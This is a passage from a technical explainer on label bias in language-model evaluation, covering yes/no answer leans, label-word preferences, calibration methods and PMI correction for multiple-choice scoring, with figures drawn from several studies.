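Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a different problem, since its accuracy of 17.5% is lower than a constant "Yes" would score. Its accuracy and its share of "Yes" answers imply a reversed signal, in which it said "Yes" to about 96% of the questions where "No" was right but only about 54% of those where "Yes" was right. A model that overlooked the "not" would behave like this, because on questions without negation Sonnet says "Yes" to 99% of the valid inferences and 35% of the invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound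 like a request for agreement. On that reading, "Yes" is a sensible reply that the benchmark counts as wrong. With "incorrect", which is not ambiguous in this way, Sonnet's accuracy is 61 points higher.

DeepSeek-R1 7B had the lowest overall accuracy in the study, 20.2%, for a third reason. It gave something other than "Yes" or "No" 61.5% of the time, and the scoring counts those responses as wrong. When it did answer "Yes" or "No", it was right about 52% of the time.

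Hasan and colleagues also report a model's "competence floor", which is the lower of its accuracy on questions where "Yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "No" is correct. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a coin flip scores 0.5. Qwen 3 0.6B has an overall accuracy of 54.8% but a floor of 0.095, because it nearly always answers "Yes". Only 9 of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5.

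The meaning a prompt gives to a label word can matter as much as the word itself. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tested how well models judged whether answers were correct when different tokens stood for "correct". Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts scored 0.754 against the benchmark labels when "0" meant correct, but only 0.479 when "No" did. Qwen2.5 14B was much less affected, scoring 0.838 and 0.802.

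### Anomaly detection in computer logs

In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) gave models five-line excerpts from computer logs and asked whether each showed an anomaly. Each of the four test sets has 150 excerpts, half of them anomalous. With no examples, Mistral-Small 22B flagged between 98.7% and 100% of the excerpts in three of the sets, and its accuracy was 50.0% to 50.7%. Studies in this field usually report F1 on the anomalies, which hides this failure because flagging every excerpt gives an F1 of 0.67.

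They also tested two other models, running each once, and reported the share of excerpts flagged and the F1 score. On a balanced set, accuracy can be calculated from these two figures.

| Log set | Claude Haiku 4.5: share flagged | Accuracy | Llama 3.1 70B: share flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BGL | 92.0% | 58.0% | 91.3% | 58.7% |
| Thunderbird | 86.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
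| HDFS | 11.3% | 54.7% | 39.3% | 52.0% |
| OpenStack | 18.0% | 46.7% | 16.0% | 48.7% |

On BGL and Thunderbird, both models reached the highest accuracy possible given how often they predicted each label. They caught every anomaly, so all their errors were normal excerpts labeled anomalous. This pattern fits a strong bias toward the anomalous label combined with a useful signal, and a better threshold would probably have raised accuracy a lot.

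The only two scores below 50% are on OpenStack, and they look different. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 27 excerpts, 11 anomalies and 16 normal ones, so its few positive answers carried no useful information. The standard error is about 3 points, so 46.7% is consistent with a model that can't tell the two classes apart. Moving the threshold might balance the positive and negative answers, but these counts give no reason to expect it to improve accuracy.

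Both models over-flag on the same two sets and under-flag on the other two, which suggests that the direction of the preference depends on the kind of log. Patel and colleagues raise this possibility and say it needs testing on more models.

A separate run tested two standard corrections on Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5 14B, using the probabilities of the answer token. Before correction, 11 of the 24 combinations of model, test set and prompt type had a predicted share below 15% or above 85%. Contextual calibration reduced this to 10, while a correction based on the average score over a batch of test items increased it to 12. These counts measure only how balanced the answers were, not whether accuracy improved.

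### When the class mix flatters the model

*Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models recognise Turkish light-verb constructions, phrases like "take a walk" in which the verb adds little meaning. Zero-shot Llama 3.1 8B favoured the more common class, "0", and got none of the 49 true examples right. The correct answer to the other 98 items is "0", so a model that always answers "0" scores 66.7%, well above uniform chance.

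In *FriendBench* (2026), models judge whether two people in a conversation know each other. The best text model correctly identified 91.7% of the strangers but only 20.8% of the familiar pairs. Its macro recall is 56%, but its accuracy could be anywhere between 21% and 92%, depending on the mix of strangers and familiar pairs in the test set. For human judges, the gap between the two recalls was never more than 10 points.

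*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing with the question. Rewording neutral English A/B questions as yes/no questions increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The effect on accuracy depended on the kind of error the model had been making on the neutral version.

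### Forecasting scientific results

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on whether specific scientific advances would happen by a given date. In the paper's table, accuracy ranges from 45.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 20B, though the text gives the lowest score as 43.5%. Always answering "No" would score 57.03%.

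The accuracies combine the original questions with versions whose right answer is reversed, to correct for response bias. Any constant answer should score 50% on this mix, so 50% is a fairer baseline than 57%, which presumably applies only to the original questions. GPT-5.4's 49.1% is then indistinguishable from guessing. Llama's 45.3% is about 7.5 standard errors below 50% with 6,411 questions, and would still be 2.5 below if related questions made the standard error three times as large.

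Label bias is a poor explanation for that gap. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 lean strongly towards "Yes" and most of the others towards "No", but the reversed versions should cancel these biases. DeepSeek R1 had the most balanced answers and still scored only 48.0%.

One published example suggests how a model could score below chance on this benchmark. GPT-5.4 answered "No" to a true, detailed claim about opioid receptors, reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely, then answered "Yes" to a false, less detailed version. If many of the true claims are more specific than the false ones, the reasonable rule of thumb that specific claims are less likely would produce wrong answers, though this is a guess from a single example. The task is feasible, since people scored 73.0% on 100 events in AI research, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same evidence.

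### Predictions from tables of data

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues turned rows of 31 datasets into text and asked four models from 2023 and 2024 for a binary prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes. They report AUROC, and a score well below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed or that the offset varies with the input.

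Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.27 at distinguishing two varieties of Turkish rice. With 1,000 rows and roughly equal classes, the standard error is about 0.02, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.35 on grading brain tumours, where GPT-4o scored 0.90, so the data contain a strong signal that Llama used backwards. On a German credit-risk dataset, all four models scored between 0.44 and 0.50, which is closer to what we would expect if they had found no signal.

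Other datasets show the opposite pattern, with good ranking but inaccurate probabilities. On a breast cancer dataset, Llama had an AUROC of 0.94, but its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 43 percentage points on average. Ren and colleagues found that such errors often go in one direction, with every probability too high or every one too low, as an offset would produce. They don't list accuracies by dataset, so it isn't clear how many of these cases would fall below chance at a threshold of 0.5.

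In text classification, newer models' scores also tend to rank examples usefully, even when the predicted labels are poor. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) found an average AUROC of up to 0.80, for Qwen 3.5 9B. Shortening the labels to single tokens often made classification worse, but the models could still tell the classes apart.

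## Where does the preference for certain answer words come from?

The oldest explanation of label bias is that a language model favours label words that were common in its training text. Later work added two other sources, the prompt and the subject of the texts being classified, and found that word frequency alone poorly predicts which label a model will favour.

### Common words

Zhao and colleagues call the preference for frequent words common-token bias. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" when the prompt contained no examples. The rate at which GPT-3 predicted each label had a correlation of 0.67 with the label's frequency in Google Ngrams, a database of word counts from scanned books. GPT-3 also tended to answer factual questions with common names such as "America" when the right answer was a rarer name.

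A correlation of 0.67 means that frequency accounts for about 45% of the variation in prediction rates. With only 14 labels, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.9. Ngrams measures word frequency in books, while GPT-3 learned mostly from web pages, which probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is. But labels also differ in more than frequency. A text about a novelist could score highly for "book" because of its content, however common the word is.

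### The prompt and the subject

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, divide label bias into three types:

- Vanilla-label bias is a preference for the word itself, without any context. Common-token bias belongs here.
- Context-label bias comes from the rest of the prompt, including its wording and any worked examples. Models tend to favour the label that appears most often among the examples (majority label bias) and labels that appear near the end (recency bias).
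- Domain-label bias comes from the subject of the texts. Medical descriptions mostly concern people with health problems, so their vocabulary may favour "sick" over "healthy" even when the patient is well.

To isolate the third type, Fei and colleagues compared a model's label probabilities for two kinds of meaningless input, random English words and random words from the dataset:

domain-label bias = ½ × Σ |p(label | English words) − p(label | dataset words)|

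Their clearest example is a task in which the model labels tweets "hate" or "neutral". Given random English words, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had no preference. Given random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. That is a log-odds gap of about 2.9, close to the offset of 3 in the earlier worked example, where the model gave nearly every input the same answer.

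GPT-J labeled most of the tweets hateful. With eight worked examples in the prompt, its macro-F1 was 32.8%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer on two equally common classes and far below the 50% expected from a coin flip. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 36.8%. Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest on detection tasks, such as identifying hate speech or irony, and smallest on inference tasks like RTE. GPT-J rarely beat random guessing on the datasets where the bias was large.

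On three tweet datasets, GPT-J's average macro-F1 fell from 56.0% with no examples to 53.7% with 16, and GPT-3's fell from 51.5% to 48.0%. The size of the domain-label bias on each dataset was similar across the five models that Fei and colleagues compared. However, four of these were GPT-3 models of different sizes, so this may not hold for models trained on other data.

The 0.95 probably overstates the preference. Nearly half of the tweets are hateful, so a random sample of their words is likely to include some from hateful tweets, which makes "hate" a fairly sensible answer. Fei and colleagues warn that hate-speech datasets also often include harmless texts that look hateful. A model that relies on word associations would misclassify these texts whatever its offset. Both the offset and these misleading texts seem to lower performance here. Correcting the offset with the dataset's own words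 raised GPT-J's macro-F1 to 61.2%, so the offset had lowered the score a lot, but the corrected score is still modest.

When Fei and colleagues replaced the label words "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with "X" and "Y", the domain-label bias nearly disappeared and uncorrected scores improved. After bias correction, though, the original words gave the best results. The association between the tweets' vocabulary and the word "hate" creates the bias, but it also seems to carry useful information.

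### Preferences that exist before any example

Guo and Yuan studied the effect of the label words more systematically. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5 9B and three diffusion language models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The diffusion models were LLaDA and iLLaDA, two separately trained base models, and a chat-tuned version of LLaDA. Each condition used 200 queries from either SST-2 or XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests. Prompts contained up to 30 worked examples in four different orders.

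The 20 pairs of label words included natural choices such as positive/negative and arbitrary ones such as circle/square. For ten of the pairs, the researchers kept the same film-review examples and changed only the label words, so any difference in results between these pairs must come from the words.

The preference varied widely across word pairs. With circle/square, the models mostly answered "circle" in 170 of the 172 conditions that had at least four examples. With strong/weak, all five models gave both answers about equally often. Most other pairs biased some models but not others. With fast/slow and eight examples, LLaDA answered "fast" to every query, while iLLaDA did so 49% of the time. The preference therefore depends on what a particular model learned, not on the word pair alone.

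To find out whether the preference exists before any examples are added, Guo and Yuan measured the label scores at the output layer for two prompts without examples. One contained the query and "Answer:", and the other contained only "Answer:". They then checked whether the favoured word was also the model's answer when the prompt included examples.

| Predictor of the answer a model settles on | Correct |
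| --- | --- |
| Word favoured with the query and no examples | 33 of 45 (73%) |
| Same, counting only log-odds gaps larger than 1 | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| Word favoured after "Answer:" alone | 28 of 37 (76%) |
| Same, counting only gaps larger than 1 | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| More frequent word, if at least 2.5 times as frequent | 7 of 14 (50%) |

A 50% baseline is too low for judging the 73%. The paper's table of results for eight examples in alternating order has 52 clear cases of a model giving mostly one answer. In 48 of them, the model favoured the word for the first class shown in the prompt, which was also the positive or safe class. Always picking this word would have been right 92% of the time, without any information about the model's preferences. The 45 cases behind the 73% also cover other orders, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the match may partly reflect a general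 lean towards the first or more positive word, both with and without examples.

Worked examples can also reverse a preference. Without examples, iLLaDA leaned slightly towards "safe" over "unsafe", but with four or more examples it answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 conditions. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", three models mostly answered "ancient" when the examples alternated between classes and "modern" when all the examples of one class came first.

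With four classes, the initial preference matters less. In a follow-up test on AG News, Guo and Yuan gave seven models 12 sets of four label words. In 435 cases a model gave mostly one answer, and in 144 of those that answer was the word the model had favoured when given no examples. That is 33%, compared with 25% expected by chance. But with north/south/east/west as the labels, LLaDA, its chat-tuned version and iLLaDA settled on "west" in every condition with at least 12 examples.

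The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers, to find the layer where the preference appears. In Llama 3 and iLLaDA, the gap between the label words' scores was close to zero through the middle layers and emerged only in the last few. In LLaDA, some pairs already had a large gap at the first layer, which represents individual tokens. This is consistent with the preference belonging to the words themselves, although the logit lens can miss information that earlier layers store in another form.

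### How much does frequency explain?

Guo and Yuan conclude that the preference is internal to the model and does not come from word frequency, because frequency predicted the preferred word in only 7 of 14 cases. With so small a sample, a 95% interval would run from 27% to 73% even if the cases were independent, so frequency could still be a fairly good predictor. Three additional word pairs count against frequency, however. After a bare "Answer:", the models favoured the rarer word in seven of nine cases, and with new/old, four of the five models favoured "old" when they were given examples.

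These results conflict less with those of Zhao and colleagues than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues compared 14 nouns, some much more common than others, in a single model, while Guo and Yuan mostly compared pairs of opposites. Total frequency is also a crude measure, because a language model learns how likely a word is in a given context. "Yes" is uncommon in running prose but common right after a question. For a classifier, the relevant figure would be how often each label word follows something like "Answer:" or "Sentiment:" in the training text, which neither study counted. The scores after a bare "Answer:" measure this indirectly.

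Training data probably matters. Guo and Yuan suggest a frequency effect to explain why different models favoured the same words in the four-class tests. LLaDA and iLLaDA, which have the same number of parameters but different training data, had trouble with largely different pairs. They also differ in the amount of data and the training procedure, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Neither study changed a model's training data to see whether its preferences changed too.

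In practice, an evaluator can't look up two label words in a frequency list and conclude which one the model will favour.

### "Yes" and "No"

Yes/no questions are the most common format with fixed label words, and several studies report that models lean towards "No". Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate lean towards "No" in 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, on four test sets where "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. Their prompt had two worked examples, the first with the answer "No" and the second with "Yes". Recency bias would favour "Yes", so it can't explain the lean, but a preference for the first label shown could.

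*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* also reports a lean towards "no", in five chat models that answered questions about legal texts. The evidence depends on the baseline, a set of neutral questions such as whether a clause is "Valid" or "Void". The first option in these questions was always the one that "yes" stood for in the yes/no version. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option for 86% of the neutral English questions. If that was partly a preference for whichever option came first, losing that preference in the yes/no version would look like a shift towards "no".

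The study's own counts allow a check that doesn't need the neutral questions. The models also answered questions of the form "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree...?". A consistent model answers "Yes" to exactly one of the two, so its shares of "Yes" on the two wordings should add up to 100%. For the English questions, the sums are:

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Sum |
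| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this measure, four of the five models lean towards "Yes" and GPT-4o is about neutral. Some of the extra "Yes" answers could come from models misreading "disagree". Either way, the counts don't support a general preference for the word "no".

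Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same questions in two formats. One required "Yes" or "No", and the other offered two statements to choose from, such as a claim and its negation. For each format, they measured how much more accurate the models were when the negative answer was correct than when the positive answer was. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, this difference was consistently larger in the yes/no format. The models therefore chose the negative answer more readily when it was the word "No" than when it was a statement with the same meaning.

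Song and colleagues then sorted questions by whether the model had correct, incorrect or no relevant information about the answer. The lean towards "No" was strongest when it had none. A constant offset would have this effect, because even a small one decides the result when there is little evidence for either answer. Song and colleagues describe the behaviour as a shortcut for missing knowledge. Their results don't show whether the offset itself grows in such cases or is just easier to see.

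The models in the largest set don't all lean toward the same answer. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's lean on their logic questions as its accuracy when "Yes" is right minus its accuracy when "No" is right, so a model that always says "Yes" gets +1 and one that always says "No" gets −1. Of the 29 models, 15 leaned toward "Yes" and 14 toward "No".

The lean can also depend on how the question is worded. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25, a lean towards "No" that comes from the negated questions. On questions without negation, it was about equally accurate where "Yes" was right (89.2%) and where "No" was right (87.0%).

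A lean towards "No" can also have several causes at once, as Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out. The word "No" might be printed last, and it also rejects whatever the question proposes. Huang asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 20 moral dilemmas, reversing the question (approve or oppose) and the order of the printed options independently. If d₁ is the lean towards "Yes" when "Yes" is printed first and d₂ the lean when "No" is printed first, then

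word effect = ½ (d₁ + d₂)

position effect = ½ (d₁ − d₂)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a d₁ of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it answered "No" to nearly everything, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The word effect was −0.70, and the position effect was −0.21, meaning a preference for the option printed last. Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer usable answers than planned, so these figures are less certain than most of the others.

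The word effect still combines a preference for the word "Yes" with a preference for agreeing. To separate them, Huang replaced "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". Sonnet 4.5 then had almost no preference for agreeing (+0.04), so its bias appears to come from the word itself. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no lean on yes/no questions (−0.08) but preferred the affirmative answer under neutral labels (+0.42). Testing Luna only with reversed yes/no questions would have missed this preference. Perhaps a pull towards the word "No" cancels it in the yes/no format, or perhaps it appears only with neutral labels.

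### Size and instruction tuning

Bhatt and Ivanova found that larger models usually spread their answers more evenly across the labels than smaller models from the same family, and that instruction-tuned models did so more than their base versions. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was less biased than the base version on all ten test sets. These results come from prompts with two worked examples, so they may not hold for zero-shot use.

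A more capable model can look less biased even if its offset is just as large, because the offset changes fewer of its answers. In the worked example with a signal of +1 or −1, an offset of 1 makes the model choose the favoured label 74% of the time. If the signal is three times as strong, the model chooses it 51% of the time with the same offset.

Bhatt and Ivanova's figures can be used to check this for Llama 3.1 8B, because accuracy after their correction roughly measures how well the model can tell the classes apart.

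| Test set | Share of the more frequent answer, base | Same, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Corrected, base | Corrected, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 70% | 66% | 74.2% | 78.8% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| bAbI | 91% | 63% | 59.0% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 69% | 54% | 79.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| EWoK (everyday knowledge) | 81% | 62% | 65.9% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |

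After correction, the base and tuned versions are within three points of each other on every set. Tuning therefore added little ability on these questions, and most of its benefit came from reducing the offset. On bAbI, tuning recovered nearly all of the 29 points that the base model had lost to label bias.

Model size and instruction tuning help less in other settings. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters on three datasets with a large domain-label bias, and the larger models were no better. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 had an average macro-F1 of 58.5%, against 47.4% for the original, but correcting for the bias still raised its score to 71.9%.

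Chat tuning sometimes made label bias worse in Guo and Yuan's diffusion models. LLaDA and its chat-tuned version started from the same weights, so differences between them come from the tuning. When the label words were natural names for the four AG News topics, the base version gave mostly one answer in 11 of 45 conditions, and the tuned version did so in 26. The tuned version also sometimes answered "neutral", which was not one of the options. Llama 3 8B Instruct, another tuned model, answered "yes" to all 200 queries when the labels were "yes" and "no" and the prompt had eight examples. Tuning may mostly help with formats that are common in the tuning data, but these studies didn't test that.

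Hasan and colleagues also found mixed results for model size across four model families. Each figure is the lean defined earlier, and a positive number means a lean toward "Yes".

| Family | Lean, from smallest to largest model |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: +0.84; 1.7B: +0.53; 4B: −0.57; 8B: +0.28; 14B: −0.39; 32B: −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 | 270M: +0.16; 1B: +0.74; 4B: +0.19; 12B: −0.02; 27B: +0.03 |
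| Gemma 4 | E2B: −0.66; E4B: −0.19; 12B: −0.13; 31B: −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7B: +0.39; 14B: +0.82; 32B: +0.73 |

The bias is generally smaller in the larger Qwen and Gemma models, but its direction switches three times in Qwen 3 as size increases, and the two larger DeepSeek-R1 models are heavily biased towards "Yes". The direction of the bias in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its direction in another, even within a family.

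### Written reasoning

When models write out their reasoning before they answer, the effect on label bias varies. In Huang's experiments, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias on yes/no questions 0.70 closer to zero. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, the change was about 0.3. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word effect about the same. GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for agreeing fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as reasoning effort increased, while its bias on yes/no questions hardly changed.

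Huang's model of the answers explains why reasoning might hide a bias without removing it. It gives the probability of a "Yes" or "No" answer in favour of a course of action as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function and θ is the model's own view of the action, which Huang estimated from separate ratings on numerical scales. The offset is m, with a sign that depends on whether "Yes" or "No" supports the action, and s measures how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. When s is small, the offset matters only for dilemmas where θ is close to zero. Opus 5 at maximum effort had an s of 0.03 and small biases throughout, but Huang notes that answers this decisive reveal little about the size of m.

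Reasoning settings also don't reliably describe what a model did. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, so its "no reasoning" and "low reasoning" conditions are mostly the same.

Song and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the lean towards "No", whereas giving the model relevant text or an "I don't know" option generally reduced it. Differences in models and questions could explain the disagreement with Huang's results. Song and colleagues used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and factual questions, while Huang used newer models and questions with no agreed answer. Reasoning may increase the lean because a model that tries to confirm a claim step by step and fails at one step concludes "No", even without evidence that the claim is false.

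Hasan and colleagues ran the DeepSeek-R1 models with reasoning turned off, so their results for these models don't bear on this question. They show only that a model trained to reason can be heavily biased when it has to answer directly.

### Scored and generated answers

An evaluator can compare the probabilities of the label words or read the answer the model writes. Guo and Yuan did both for 1,502 conditions. The share of answers that went to the first label differed between the two methods by less than 10 percentage points in 88% of conditions and by less than 30 points in 95%. For prompts with worked examples, then, the probabilities are usually a good guide to what the model would write.

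This is weak evidence about zero-shot use. Guo and Yuan left out 47 of their 50 zero-shot conditions with generated answers because at least 98% of the outputs contained neither label word. In those conditions, the scores rank two words that the model almost never writes. The ranking can still separate the classes, but a bias in the scores is then not a bias in the answers the model writes.

The two methods can also disagree when the model does use the labels. With true/false as the label words, the chat-tuned LLaDA wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of the queries, depending on the number of alternating examples. Picking the higher-scoring label from a single pass through the model was 65% to 94% accurate on the same queries. The scores contained useful information that the model lost when it filled in the answer over several rounds. None of the left-to-right models had such a persistent mismatch.

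Huang tested a third method, in which the model describes its decision in its own words and a second model classifies the text, so the first model's task no longer includes the answer words. Both of the models that Huang used as judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. For each dilemma, the decisions also agreed well with the numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across model settings. This agreement is evidence that the method captures a model's stable view, but because moral dilemmas have no answer key, it can't show whether free text would make a classifier more accurate.

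## Why can the right multiple-choice answer score worse than a random pick?

With fixed labels such as "Yes" and "No", the simplest description of label bias is a single offset that shifts every question the same way. But many multiple-choice tests give each question its own options, and evaluators often score the full text of each option as a continuation of the question. Each option then has its own prior, which is the probability the model assigns to the string without seeing the question. The offset between two options is the difference between their log-priors, so it changes from question to question. If right answers tend to be less probable strings than wrong ones, these offsets usually favour a wrong answer, and accuracy can fall below uniform chance.

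The clearest case is OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options each, on which random guessing scores 25%. Holtzman and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 without listing the options in the prompt and counted the most probable option as its answer. It scored 17.2% on 500 questions, which is four standard errors below chance, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. They also ranked the options by their probability after the words "the answer is:", without the question. This prior-only method scored 10.0%, and between 10.0% and 11.4% across all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Someone could score about 30% without reading the questions by ruling out the option this method ranks first and guessing among the other three.

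At one stage of writing the dataset, the right answer was option A in 69% of the questions, so the dataset's creators shuffled the options. A model that prefers common phrases would therefore choose A, B, C and D about equally often, and the share of predictions for each letter would not reveal that preference.

### Why are the right answers less probable?

The way people wrote the questions is part of the explanation. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowd workers turned a science fact into a question with one right and three wrong options. Each worker then ran the question through two simple solvers, one that searched a text collection and one that relied on word associations. If either solver found the right answer, the worker had to edit the question and try again. At least four out of five other workers then had to answer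 it correctly. The surviving questions have right answers that are clear to people but have no obvious verbal link to the question.

Those solvers compare each option with the question, whereas the prior does not depend on the question. ARC, a collection of school science exam questions, provides evidence that this kind of filter affects the prior's accuracy too. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) puts the questions that both a retrieval solver and a word co-occurrence solver got wrong in ARC's Challenge set, and the rest in its Easy set. Chance is about 25%, and GPT-3's prior alone scores 31.6% to 36.2% on ARC-Easy but only 21.1% to 22.6% on ARC-Challenge. Because both sets come from the same pool of questions, splitting them by whether simple solvers fail was enough to move the prior from above chance to slightly below it.

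The 10% on OpenBookQA is much lower, so the filter probably doesn't fully explain it. Length may contribute, because longer strings usually have lower probabilities. Mihaylov and colleagues report that the right answer is the longest option in 18.6% of the questions and the shortest in only 3.6%. The workers also invented the wrong options, and may have filled them with common words. Right and wrong options seem to differ in ways that don't depend on the question, since simple trained baselines, including one that ignored the question text, scored up to 48%. How much each factor contributes is unknown, and measuring it would take an experiment that varies how people write the options while keeping the questions fixed.

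### Several wordings for one answer

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the low scores to surface form competition, in which different strings for the same idea split its probability. In their example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may well put most of the probability on other names for a bath, such as "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are not among the options.

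Suppose the model gives 50% to "Bathtub" and 10% to "A bathtub", neither of which is a listed option, 0.1% to the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", and 0.4% to a wrong option, "Puddle". It has put about 60% on the right idea, but an evaluator who compares only the listed options will record "Puddle". In general, this scoring method favours answers with few synonyms.

Competition between wordings and a low prior are different reasons the right answer can score badly, although they often occur together. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and would have a low probability even if English had no other word for a bath. An evaluator can undo the effect of the prior by using the probability of each listed string without the question, but undoing the competition would require adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each option.

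### Subtracting the prior

The correction in *Surface Form Competition* takes the second approach. For a question x and an option y, the score is

score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | domain phrase)

The domain phrase is the generic prompt without the question, such as "the answer is:". If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001% after this phrase and "Puddle" has 0.1%, their scores are log(0.1/0.001) = 4.6 and log(0.4/0.1) = 1.4, and "Whirlpool bath" wins. The gap between two options is now

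gap = [log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x)] − [log P(y₁ | domain phrase) − log P(y₂ | domain phrase)]

The second bracket estimates the offset for this pair of options. Contextual calibration estimates one correction for a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't directly apply when every question has different options.

The name of the score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, comes from information theory. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent:

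PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Holtzman and colleagues replaced P(y) with the answer's probability after the domain phrase because their estimates of P(y) varied wildly. Language models don't learn to estimate how likely an isolated excerpt is, and many answers are very rare in web text.

PMI is symmetric, so it also equals log P(x | y) − log P(x). The last term is the same for every option, so the option with the highest PMI is the one that makes the question most probable. The co-occurrence solver behind ARC-Challenge also uses PMI, but calculates it from how often words appear within ten words of each other in a text collection.

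The table shows accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3. "Averaged" means that the score is the average log-probability per token.

| Test set | Chance | GPT-3 size | Prior alone | Raw | Averaged | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 2.7B | 10.0% | 17.2% | 27.2% | 42.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 175B | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 2.7B | 21.1% | 21.6% | 25.5% | 30.5% |
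| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 175B | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| COPA | 50% | 2.7B | 54.8% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| COPA | 50% | 175B | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 2.7B | 31.6% | 50.4% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 175B | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 2.7B | 31.1% | 34.5% | 41.4% | 34.2% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 175B | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

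On OpenBookQA, the correction raises accuracy by about 25 points for both models. The smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, scored 32.4% after correction, nearly the same as the 33.2% that the largest GPT-3 got from raw probabilities. So the raw scores on this benchmark reflect the options' wording more than the models' knowledge of science.

### When the prior helps

The correction lowered accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and the wrong endings come from GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of these endings are on topic but strange on their own, so how natural an ending sounds is a clue to whether it is right. Subtracting the prior removes that clue. On ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases to which a model assigns high probability in any context.

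Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found the same pattern on ARC-Easy with a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained. It scored 71.6% when answers were chosen by raw probability, 65.7% by the average per token and 61.2% by PMI.

The prior-only score is a useful sign of whether the correction will help. The correction helps a lot where the score is well below chance, as on OpenBookQA, and hurts on the two sets where it is furthest above chance. COPA is an exception, because its score is slightly above chance but all four GPT-3 models still improved. Calculating the score also requires the right answers, which an evaluator has for a benchmark but not for new data.

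### The flipped COPA test

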